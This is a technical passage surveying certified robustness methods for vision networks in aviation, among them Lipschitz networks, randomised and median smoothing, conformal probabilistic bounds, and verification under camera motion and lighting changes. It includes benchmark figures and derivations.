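For the same reason, the 81.7% for CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 66.04% from MTL-IBP. An $L_2$ ball needs a radius of about 0.43 to contain every change of up to 2/255 per entry. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), and this guarantee is harder to achieve because the $L_2$ ball is much larger than the set of those per-entry changes.

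Lipschitz networks can also target the $L_\infty$ ball directly. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, one such network, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 8/255, well above the best ReLU network. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet only 18.18%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at large perturbations.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the idea to networks that label every pixel, and reports little extra computation during training. One run of the network gives a radius for each pixel, calculated from that pixel's margin. The changes in all the pixels' scores together can't exceed $L\|\delta\|_2$, so the minimum disturbance guaranteed by the certificate grows with the number of labels changed. With $L=1$ and a margin of 4 everywhere, changing one pixel's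 label takes a disturbance of length at least 2.83, and changing 100 labels takes at least $\sqrt{100}\times2.83=28.3$. This suits requirements that allow a small share of wrong pixels.

### Whether the trade is worthwhile

Melis and colleagues report what certification costs relative to attack-trained networks of the same design. "Under attack" means the accuracy that remains after AutoAttack.

| Images and $\varepsilon$ | Attack-trained: standard | Under attack | Certified training: standard | Under attack | Certified |
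|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Certified training barely reduces accuracy on handwritten digits, but on colour photographs at 8/255 it lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on unaltered images, which make up most of a camera's input. The attack-trained network is also more accurate under attack, so certified training has not made the network more robust to any attack in this test. Critics can add that someone able to alter every pixel in an aircraft's camera could probably replace the whole image. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also notes that training with interval bounds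 or linear relaxations worked for only a narrow range of network designs until very recently.

The case for certification is that the 41.99% is only an upper limit. De Palma and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have broken earlier defences. A new attack could lower the 41.99%, but it could not push the certified network below 35.84%. When α,β-CROWN was given ten images and 1,000 seconds for each, it could not certify any of them for any of the attack-trained networks. These networks are therefore of no use to an assessor who needs a proof. In operation, Lipschitz networks can also compute a radius for every new camera image without knowing its correct label, so the system could treat results with a small radius cautiously.

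The loss of accuracy at 8/255 seems too large for most perception tasks, unless the rules require a proof and the task is much easier than CIFAR-10. It is easier to justify at smaller perturbations. The loss may also shrink, since photographs of different objects usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixels, so a network could in principle be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt with artificial images was both more accurate and more robust than the smaller one.

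For measurements, part of the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a network's estimate of the runway distance must change by less than 5 metres whenever no brightness value changes by more than one step, in any possible image. A photograph taken at 1,000 metres can be blended into one taken at 2,000 metres by changing each brightness value by at most one step at a time. If the network is right about both photographs, its estimate must change by 1,000 metres, which takes more than 200 steps, so at least one brightness value must differ by more than 200 of the 255 steps. Two hazy photographs may not differ that much, and then no network can be both this stable and right about both distances. Requiring stability only for realistic images would avoid the conflict, because most of the blends are not realistic, but a Lipschitz constant calculated from the layer norms applies to every image, including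 the blends.

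## Certificates obtained by random sampling

A Lipschitz certificate is only useful for a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing gives a similar $L_2$ certificate for any classifier, however large, by running it on many noisy copies of an image and counting how often it predicts each class. This takes thousands of runs per image, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

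### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the image, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to assign to such a noisy copy:

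$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big[f(x+e)=c\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ assigns the winning class with probability at least $p$, where $p>\tfrac12$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every image whose $L_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$ and the radius is 1.16.

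The proof looks for the base classifier whose vote suffers most when a change $\delta$ shifts the image and all its noisy copies with it. This turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift, its share of votes for the original class is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% for a change of length 0.5, to 63% for length 1 and to 50% for length 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes. The formula is the best possible if only $p$ is known about $f$, because $f$ might have this flat boundary.

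Since the theorem assumes nothing about $f$, attention layers and max pooling cause no difficulty. The base classifier may even behave randomly. Changes in the order of a sum, which can invalidate a verifier's proof for the deployed network, therefore do no harm if the developer collects the votes on the computer that will be used in flight. (The noise still comes from a program with finite precision, so it is only approximately Gaussian.)

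### The radius in brightness steps

If a change of length 1.16 affects all 150,528 entries of a 224 × 224 colour image equally, each moves by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.003\approx\frac{0.8}{255},$$

which is less than one brightness step. The certificate does cover images in which up to about 88,000 entries move by one full step while the rest stay the same, or in which a single entry moves from black to full brightness. Covering every change of up to 2/255 per entry would take a radius of 3.04.

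The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With $\sigma=0.5$, its typical length is about 194, or 167 times the certified radius. A base classifier trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy then drops sharply. Developers therefore usually train the base classifier on noisy images. A larger $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

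### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate it. They run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often $f$ returns that class. From this count they compute a lower limit on $p$ that is correct with 99.9% confidence, and the procedure abstains if the limit is at most 0.5. Establishing $p\ge0.99$ requires $f$ to return the guessed class for about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, or for at least 999 if only 1,000 copies are used.

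Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p=1$. If all $n$ copies agree and $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of error, the lower limit on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table shows this cap for $\alpha=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The times are scaled from the 110 seconds a ResNet-50 took to process 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph on one graphics card.

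| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p$ if all agree | Largest possible radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 110 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 | 18 min |

A camera that takes 30 images per second would record 3,300 more during those 110 seconds. Such hardware is therefore too slow to compute a radius for every image during flight, but engineers can certify a set of test images beforehand.

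Classifying an image without certifying a radius takes fewer copies. With 100 copies and $\sigma=0.25$, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, still too slow to process 30 images per second. The procedure also abstained on 12% of the ImageNet test images, because neither of the two leading classes was clearly ahead. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%.

Lin and colleagues reduce the time by replacing most of the network with a linear approximation around the image. One run then gives an approximate distribution of the scores under noise, and sampling votes from that distribution takes little compute. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and give a theoretical argument that the certificate is valid. However, the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the error in the approximation, which the original method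 avoids by sampling the network itself. The approximation also assumes small noise, which is hard to reconcile with a typical noise length of 194. The guarantee is weaker than the original one unless a developer can also bound the approximation error.

### What the certificate covers

The 99.9% confidence means there is at most a 0.1% chance that unlucky noise draws make the stated radius too large. If the certificate is correct, no image inside the radius changes class, including any that an attacker might choose. Among 10,000 certified test images, one should expect up to ten incorrect certificates.

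Hu and colleagues, who developed the competing LipNeXt, argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more samples. The second point seems overstated. The cap depends only on $\alpha^{1/n}$, so reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many samples for the same cap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also found that certified accuracy changed little with $\alpha$. But no number of samples removes the error, which matters if a regulation requires a proof.

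The certificate also does not cover the base classifier. For example, a base classifier might take a single brightness value and be wrong only between 0.499 and 0.501. At a brightness of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, only 0.3% of noisy copies fall in that range, so the smoothed classifier is correct with a radius of about 0.68, even though the base classifier is wrong at 0.5. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time therefore has no guarantee.

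In operation, the aircraft would only approximate $g$, by a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. The procedure abstains when the vote is close, which limits the probability of returning a class other than $g$'s to $\alpha$. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote near 50%. The smoothed classifier $g$ then still gives the correct class, but the system often abstains.

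### Results on ImageNet

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to be trained on noisy images. The diffusion model denoises each noisy copy in a single pass, and the classifier then labels the result. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the two models together can serve as $f$.

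The table gives certified accuracy, with standard accuracy in brackets. The last column shows the best of the other smoothing methods in their comparison.

| $L_2$ radius | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter | Carlini and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 30.4% |
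| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 23.4% |

The noise level differs between rows, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. Denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3, which is roughly what is needed to cover a change of two brightness steps in every entry, denoising is ten points behind the best alternative.

At a radius of 1, the certified accuracy of 54.3% is more than twice the largest LipNeXt's 22.4%, and standard accuracy is also much higher. But LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic and takes one run, whereas Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and models trained on additional data. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for the combined model, processing 32 images at a time. A certificate takes over four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32.

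More denoising steps do not always help. Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did better after a single step than after the full sequence, probably because each further step adds new noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 20 steps but guides them with the original image. On 250 ImageNet photographs, its best variant reached standard accuracies of 70%, 60% and 48% at noise levels of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

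The certified radius also depends on the formula used to calculate it from the votes. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares smoothing with an older certificate based on differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal data. Two small transformers for CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy, 81.6% and 81.1%, but smoothing certified 75.8% of the images at a radius of 0.05 and the older certificate 51.7%. The paper also warns against reading certified accuracy alone, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius on every image it classifies correctly.

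### Measurements, boxes and pixel labels

The same argument works for any yes-or-no condition on the output. Suppose the condition is that a detector's final list contains a runway box with sufficient overlap, and that it holds for at least 99.9% of the noisy copies with $\sigma=0.5$. For any change of length up to 0.5, it then still holds for at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.999)-1\big)\approx98.2\%$$

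of the noisy copies. The detector can include non-maximum suppression, which is so hard to encode for a verifier, because the method only needs its final output.

When a network outputs a measurement, engineers can replace the vote with the median of the outputs, a technique called median smoothing. If the image changes by a length of at most $r$, the new median lies between the percentiles $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the original outputs. With $r=\sigma=0.5$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 68% of the noisy copies give runway distances between 980 and 1,030 metres, with 16% on either side, no such change can move the median outside that range. The percentiles again need confidence limits. Box edges are measurements too, but a detector may find different numbers of boxes in different noisy copies, so it also needs a rule for which boxes to compare. Researchers have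 also extended smoothing to camera movements.

Segmentation requires a vote at every pixel. According to slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, smoothing was the only existing way to certify pixel labels in large segmentation networks. The method SegCertify sets a threshold $\tau$ and certifies a pixel if one class gets at least that share of the votes. All certified pixels have the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$.

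Testing many pixels increases the chance that at least one certificate is false. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of pixels. For a single pixel with a unanimous vote, 25 copies are needed to show with 99.9% confidence that its share is at least 0.75. For all 307,200 pixels of the runway camera together, 68 copies are enough if every vote is unanimous. Pixels with divided votes, such as those along object edges, need many more copies or remain uncertified.

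### Bounding the outputs for most perturbations

Unlike smoothing, which replaces the original network with a vote, conformal methods keep the network and use random samples to bound its outputs. These bounds hold only for most inputs in the perturbation set. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents such a method.

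The user chooses an image, a perturbation set around it and a probability distribution over that set, for instance a uniform one. A first batch of random altered images gives every output $y_k$ a centre $c_k$, its average, and a scale $\tau_k$, its largest observed distance from the centre. For each of $m$ further altered images, the method computes a score,

$$R=\max_k\frac{|y_k-c_k|}{\tau_k}.$$

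The method sorts the scores in ascending order and picks one near the top, $R_\ell$, where $\ell$ is its position. The bounds for all outputs at once are $c_k\pm\tau_kR_\ell$.

With $m=8{,}000$ and $\ell=7{,}999$, only one score lies above $R_\ell$. If the bounds missed the outputs for more than 0.1% of all altered images, one would expect more than eight such scores, and the probability of getting at most one is about 0.3%. So, with 99.7% confidence, the bounds contain the outputs for at least 99.9% of the altered images. With 200,000 samples and the third-highest score, they contain at least 99.99% with a confidence above 99.9999%. The calculation does not depend on the type or depth of the network.

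A verifier can then treat the bounds like any others. If the lower limit for a pixel's original class is above the upper limits for all other classes, the method labels the pixel robust. If this is true of another class instead, the method labels the pixel not robust. If the intervals overlap, the pixel's status is unknown.

The bounds can be loose because a single multiplier $R_\ell$ stretches the intervals of all outputs, and a network for CamVid street scenes has 8.3 million outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, written by the Vanderbilt University group that develops NNV3, describes how the NeurIPS method tightens them. The method first finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the outputs. It then trains a small ReLU network to predict the position along these directions, and bounds this substitute with star sets. Sampling is needed only to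 bound the difference between the substitute and the real network, which is usually much smaller than the outputs themselves. Adding the two sets gives the final bounds.

In a follow-up, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, replaced the small network with a projection onto the convex region spanned by sampled outputs. They report the following average times:

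| Images | Parameters | Input values | Samples | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid street scenes | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The stated confidence is 99.7% in each case. The Cityscapes run used the simpler version without a substitute. These networks are far beyond what a verifier can handle with so many free inputs. However, the sampling must be repeated for every new image, so the method is no more suitable than smoothing for certifying images in flight, although the finished network runs only once per image, without added noise.

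### Why random samples miss the worst case

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared their conformal method with SegCertify. SegCertify left 7% of the pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17 and 39% at 0.82, while the conformal method left less than 0.08% at both radii. The two methods give different guarantees, however. SegCertify's covers every change within the radius, while the conformal one covers 99% of changes drawn uniformly from the ball of that radius, so the lower percentage does not mean that the network is almost perfectly robust.

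Nearly all of those random changes are harmless. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.82 spread at random over 6.3 million entries typically moves each entry by less than a tenth of a brightness step (1/255). An attacker could make a change of the same length by moving 100 entries by 21 steps each.

The direction of a change matters even more than its size. Suppose a pixel's margin depends linearly on the image, and the worst change of a given length lowers the margin by 10. In 6.3 million dimensions, a typical random change of the same length moves it by only about $10/\sqrt{6.3\text{ million}}$, or 0.004. The probability that a random change has at least 1% of the worst effect is below $10^{-136}$, so no feasible number of samples would reveal the danger.

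The problem remains when only a few pixels vary. In another experiment, Hashemi and colleagues allowed selected bright pixels to darken, with each colour channel varying independently. If 50 pixels can darken, a uniform sample puts all 150 channel values in the darkest tenth of their ranges with probability $10^{-150}$, yet a shadow could darken them all that much. A distribution that darkens the pixels together would cover shadows better, but the user has to think of it beforehand.

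Conformal bounds are better suited to random sensor noise than to perturbations chosen to cause errors. They support a useful claim about a single image if the sampling distribution matches the real sensor's noise. Hashemi and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending the method to the worst distribution within some range.

NNV3 now offers both sound and conformal analysis. Tumlin and colleagues describe the conformal mode as a complement for networks on which sound analysis is intractable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records that the tool's entry already included this mode, with the warning that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives a positive result from NNV3 should therefore ask which mode produced it and, if it was the conformal mode, which distribution the samples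 came from.

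## Changes of viewpoint, lighting and scene

Most disturbances to the images from an aircraft's camera change many pixels together rather than each pixel independently. The aircraft may roll, the light may fade, or the camera may sit a few millimetres from where its designers assumed. Each of these disturbances alters most of the image but can be described completely by one or two numbers.

If the runway camera rolls by one degree, the scene at a corner of its 640 × 480 image, 400 pixels from the centre, moves by $400\times\pi/180\approx7$ pixels. A marking five pixels wide there moves entirely onto pixels that previously showed asphalt. If the marking has a brightness of 0.6 and the asphalt 0.2, those pixels change by 0.4, or 102 brightness steps.

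An $L_\infty$ ball that contains the rolled image therefore needs $\varepsilon=0.4$. But a ball with $\varepsilon=0.2$ already contains an image in which the marking and the asphalt both have a brightness of 0.4, and no network can find the marking in that image. So the specification is false even for a network that handles a roll of one degree perfectly.

Describing the perturbation set by the few numbers that vary avoids this problem. The verifier treats these numbers as the input, and the formula that computes the altered image from them as extra layers in front of the network. With so few inputs, input splitting also becomes practical.

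### Brightness and contrast

A change of contrast $a$ and brightness $b$ turns each value $x_{0,i}$ of the anchor image into

$$x_i=a\,x_{0,i}+b .$$

Since the anchor is fixed, this is linear in $a$ and $b$, so it is an ordinary layer with two inputs, and bound propagation loses no precision there. *GSmooth* (2022), a paper on certifying image transformations, lists a method called Semantify-NN that uses such a preprocessing layer. Real cameras also cut off values below 0 and above 1, which can be expressed with two ReLUs: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$.

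Separate limits for each pixel would lose this advantage. Suppose $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The marking is then always brighter than the asphalt by $0.4a$, which is at least 0.32. A box, which limits each pixel separately, would let the marking range from 0.38 to 0.82 and the asphalt from 0.06 to 0.34, so it would allow a difference of only 0.04.

A shadow with a fixed outline is linear too, because it subtracts a multiple of a fixed image. If the shadow can move, its position enters the formula nonlinearly, which makes verification difficult in the same way as a rotation does.

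### Rotation and perspective

After a rotation, each pixel shows a point that was elsewhere in the original image. That point usually lies between four original pixels, and the standard method, bilinear interpolation, sets the new pixel's value to a weighted average of theirs. As the angle grows, a pixel that a bright marking passes over becomes brighter and then darker again, so its value follows a curve.

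If only finitely many changes are possible, engineers can test them all. According to *GSmooth*, a tool called VeriVis does this. For example, shifting an image by up to ten whole pixels in each direction gives 21 × 21 = 441 images. For a continuous range of angles, a verifier has to enclose the curve that each pixel's value follows as the angle changes. Intervals are the simplest way to do this, but they lose the connection between pixels. A method called DeepG instead encloses each curve between two linear functions of the angle.

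Plane rotations do not cover perspective. When a camera turns sideways or moves, near and far parts of the scene shift by different amounts. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend linear bounds to this case for flat scenes such as runways and traffic signs. Two views of a plane are related by a homography, a matrix

$$H=K\Big(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)K^{-1}.$$

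$K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ describe how it turned and moved, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the plane. To map a pixel $(u,v)$, one multiplies $H$ by the vector $(u,v,1)$ and divides the first two components of the result by the third, which produces the perspective. If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so it holds for scenes of any shape.

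For a sideways turn (yaw) by an angle $\psi$, a pixel at horizontal distance $s$ from the image centre takes its value from the distance

$$f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+s\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-s\sin\psi},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f=500$ and a turn of one degree, the shift is 8.7 pixels at the centre and 11.6 pixels at $s=280$.

Durand and colleagues bound each pixel's value as follows. They divide the range of angles into parts, compute the value at sample angles, and fit a straight line below the samples in each part. Between samples, the true curve could still dip below the line. Let $J(\psi)$ be the height of the line minus that of the curve, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast $J$ can change. Between two neighbouring samples $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$,

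$$J(\psi)\le\frac{J(\psi_0)+J(\psi_1)}{2}+\frac{L}{2}\,|\psi_1-\psi_0| .$$

If two samples are 0.1 degrees apart, the line touches the curve at both, and $L$ is 0.2 per degree, then the curve can dip at most 0.01 below the line between them. Halving the interval halves this limit. Once the limit is small enough, lowering the line by that amount makes it a guaranteed lower bound. An upper bound works the same way.

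$L$ follows from the derivative of the homography and the largest brightness change between neighbouring pixels. The formula is undefined where its denominator is zero, but in these experiments that happened only at angles of 72 degrees or more.

### How well networks withstand a moving camera

Durand and colleagues used networks from the verification contest and 100 test images for each of three datasets. They passed the bounds to VENUS, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and varied only one kind of movement at a time. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust.

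| Movement | Range | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (sideways turn) | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

In this set-up, a roll rotates the image in its plane, and a sideways movement shears, or slants, it. Developers often include rotations and shears in training, which may explain the better results in those rows. The distances in metres are somewhat artificial, since a photograph of a digit has no natural camera height or focal length.

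Computing the bounds on a laptop took an average of 42 seconds for the digits, 31 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 5 minutes for the traffic signs. Verification then took 8 seconds, 41 seconds and 89 minutes respectively. For plane rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the new program computed the bounds in 99 seconds, compared with 910 seconds for the method it builds on.

The result depends strongly on the range of angles. For the digit classifier, the share of images proved robust to yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. The result also depends on how the program fills the parts of the turned image that lie outside the original photograph, where a real camera would show more of the scene. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the share was 34% with black filling and 42% with mirrored image content.

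The zeros for the traffic signs do not mean that every image has a counterexample, because VENUS timed out 178 times on this dataset, compared with twice on CIFAR-10 and never on the digits. The set between the bounds also contains images that no camera position produces, so some counterexamples may not be real views. Still, no verifier proved anything about the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 contest either.

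The most relevant test for aviation used a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, to help decide whether to continue the approach. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Durand and colleagues, two of whom work for the air-taxi maker Joby Aviation, could certify 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. The rotations are much harder to certify because they shift the image much more. With a focal length of 500 pixels, rotating the camera by one degree moves a runway 500 metres away by 8.7 pixels, while moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the runway by 0.1 pixels.

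A real camera can rotate about three axes and move along three axes at once. A grid with 100 samples per parameter has 100 points for one parameter and $10^{12}$ for all six. Other sampling methods can be more efficient than a grid, but the advantage of having few parameters shrinks quickly as their number grows.

### Scenes with depth

Describing how a hangar hides part of the runway as the camera moves requires a three-dimensional model of the scene, because a homography cannot represent this change. For the contest's MetaRoom benchmark, whose boxes represent camera motion, the limits for each pixel were computed by projecting a dense point cloud of indoor rooms, in which every point has a position and a colour.

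Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances, refuted 6 and left 1 open. But the camera moves by only about 0.00001 metres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. If the 56-pixel-wide image spans 60 degrees, this turn shifts the scene by about 0.0002 pixels. Covering one degree would take 2,000 such proofs per image. Eight verifiers each proved at least 90 instances, which also suggests that such small ranges make the task easy.

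With larger ranges, per-pixel limits soon become too wide to prove anything. With direct projection from points, even a tiny movement can also make a pixel's colour jump, because a different point can become the nearest one.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute guaranteed limits for a smoother kind of scene model, made of hundreds of thousands of soft, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats. A program can learn such a model from ordinary photographs. If blob $i$ has colour $c_i$, depth $d_i$ and opacity $a_i$ at a given pixel, the pixel's colour is

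$$\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j:\,d_j<d_i}(1-a_j),$$

so each blob contributes its colour, dimmed by the blobs in front of it.

CROWN's linear bounds suit most steps of this calculation, but not the step where the usual program sorts the blobs by depth. A moving camera can change their order, and merging all the possible orders can produce an upper limit of white if red, green and blue blobs could each be in front. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by bounding, for each pair of blobs, whether one is in front of the other. Their program handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and allows the camera to both move and rotate. It ran 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which used scenes made of triangles and allowed no rotations. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, for instance while a camera slides 10 centimetres sideways past a toy bulldozer. A verifier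 can use these limits as a box, which, as usual, loses the connection between pixels.

### Smoothing over the movement

Smoothing also works when the noise is added to the camera's roll angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction over randomly rolled views, and the certified radius is an angle. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees and 99% of predictions for the winning class, the radius is $2\times2.33\approx4.7$ degrees, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

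The theorem requires that two successive rolls have the same effect as one roll by the sum of the angles. This holds for a camera but only approximately for a stored image, which loses its corners and some sharpness each time a program rotates it. *GSmooth* extends smoothing to more complicated transformations. On simple ones, such as blurring and shifting, it performs about as well as TSS, an earlier smoothing method.

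For camera motion, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) mentions camera-motion smoothing and pixel-wise smoothing. Durand and colleagues point out that pixel-wise smoothing needs a point cloud of the scene, which is acceptable for checking a network before deployment. In flight, however, a vote over neighbouring camera positions needs views that the aircraft's single camera has not taken.

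### Scenes drawn by another network

Many scenes have no usable formula, but a network can learn to draw them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to check a perception network used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network takes an image of the runway from a camera on the wing of a small Cessna and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p-0.44\theta$.

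The researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from the training images. The generator receives $p$, $\theta$ and two latents, which are numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of one input per pixel, and the specification no longer has to define which pixel arrays show a runway.

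Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem considerably. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) notes that the original images had 200 × 360 pixels in colour, whereas the perception network received 8 × 16 pixels in grey. Katz and colleagues also replaced the convolutional generator with a plain ReLU network of four layers with 256 units each, trained to imitate it.

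They then divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier combining DeepZ with input splitting computed the smallest and largest steering angle for any state in the cell and any latents in the allowed range. The equations of motion for a speed $v$, a wheelbase $\ell$ and a steering angle $\phi$,

$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{\ell}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

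show which cells the aircraft can reach next. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway.

The proof shows that from any start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft will be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge with larger heading errors in which the aircraft points outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. This result is more useful than local robustness at many anchors because it concerns what the aircraft does.

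Several contest benchmarks use the same construction. In one, the verifier must prove that the taxiing network stays close to a set of simple linear formulas; α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 instances and refuted the other. Another joins a generator, which produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, to a network that estimates the distance. The generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. Of 21 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12.

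The distribution-shift benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generator trained to slant handwritten digits. The input is the 784 pixels of a fixed image and eight latent variables that vary within a ball. Ladner and colleagues report 64 proofs and 8 refutations for the 72 instances, and six verifiers solved all of them. A slant could also be written as a formula, so the benchmark mainly tests the method, which would be more useful for changes that nobody can express that way.

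### Images the generator cannot make

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only the images the generator can produce. If it never produces a skid mark, the proof does not cover runways with skid marks. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues tried drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have been valid but nearly useless.

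They measured the gap by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can produce. The generator's recall is the share of training images for which this closest image is within a given distance. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black. The faulty generator scored clearly worse than the one they used. They also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and the paths looked similar.

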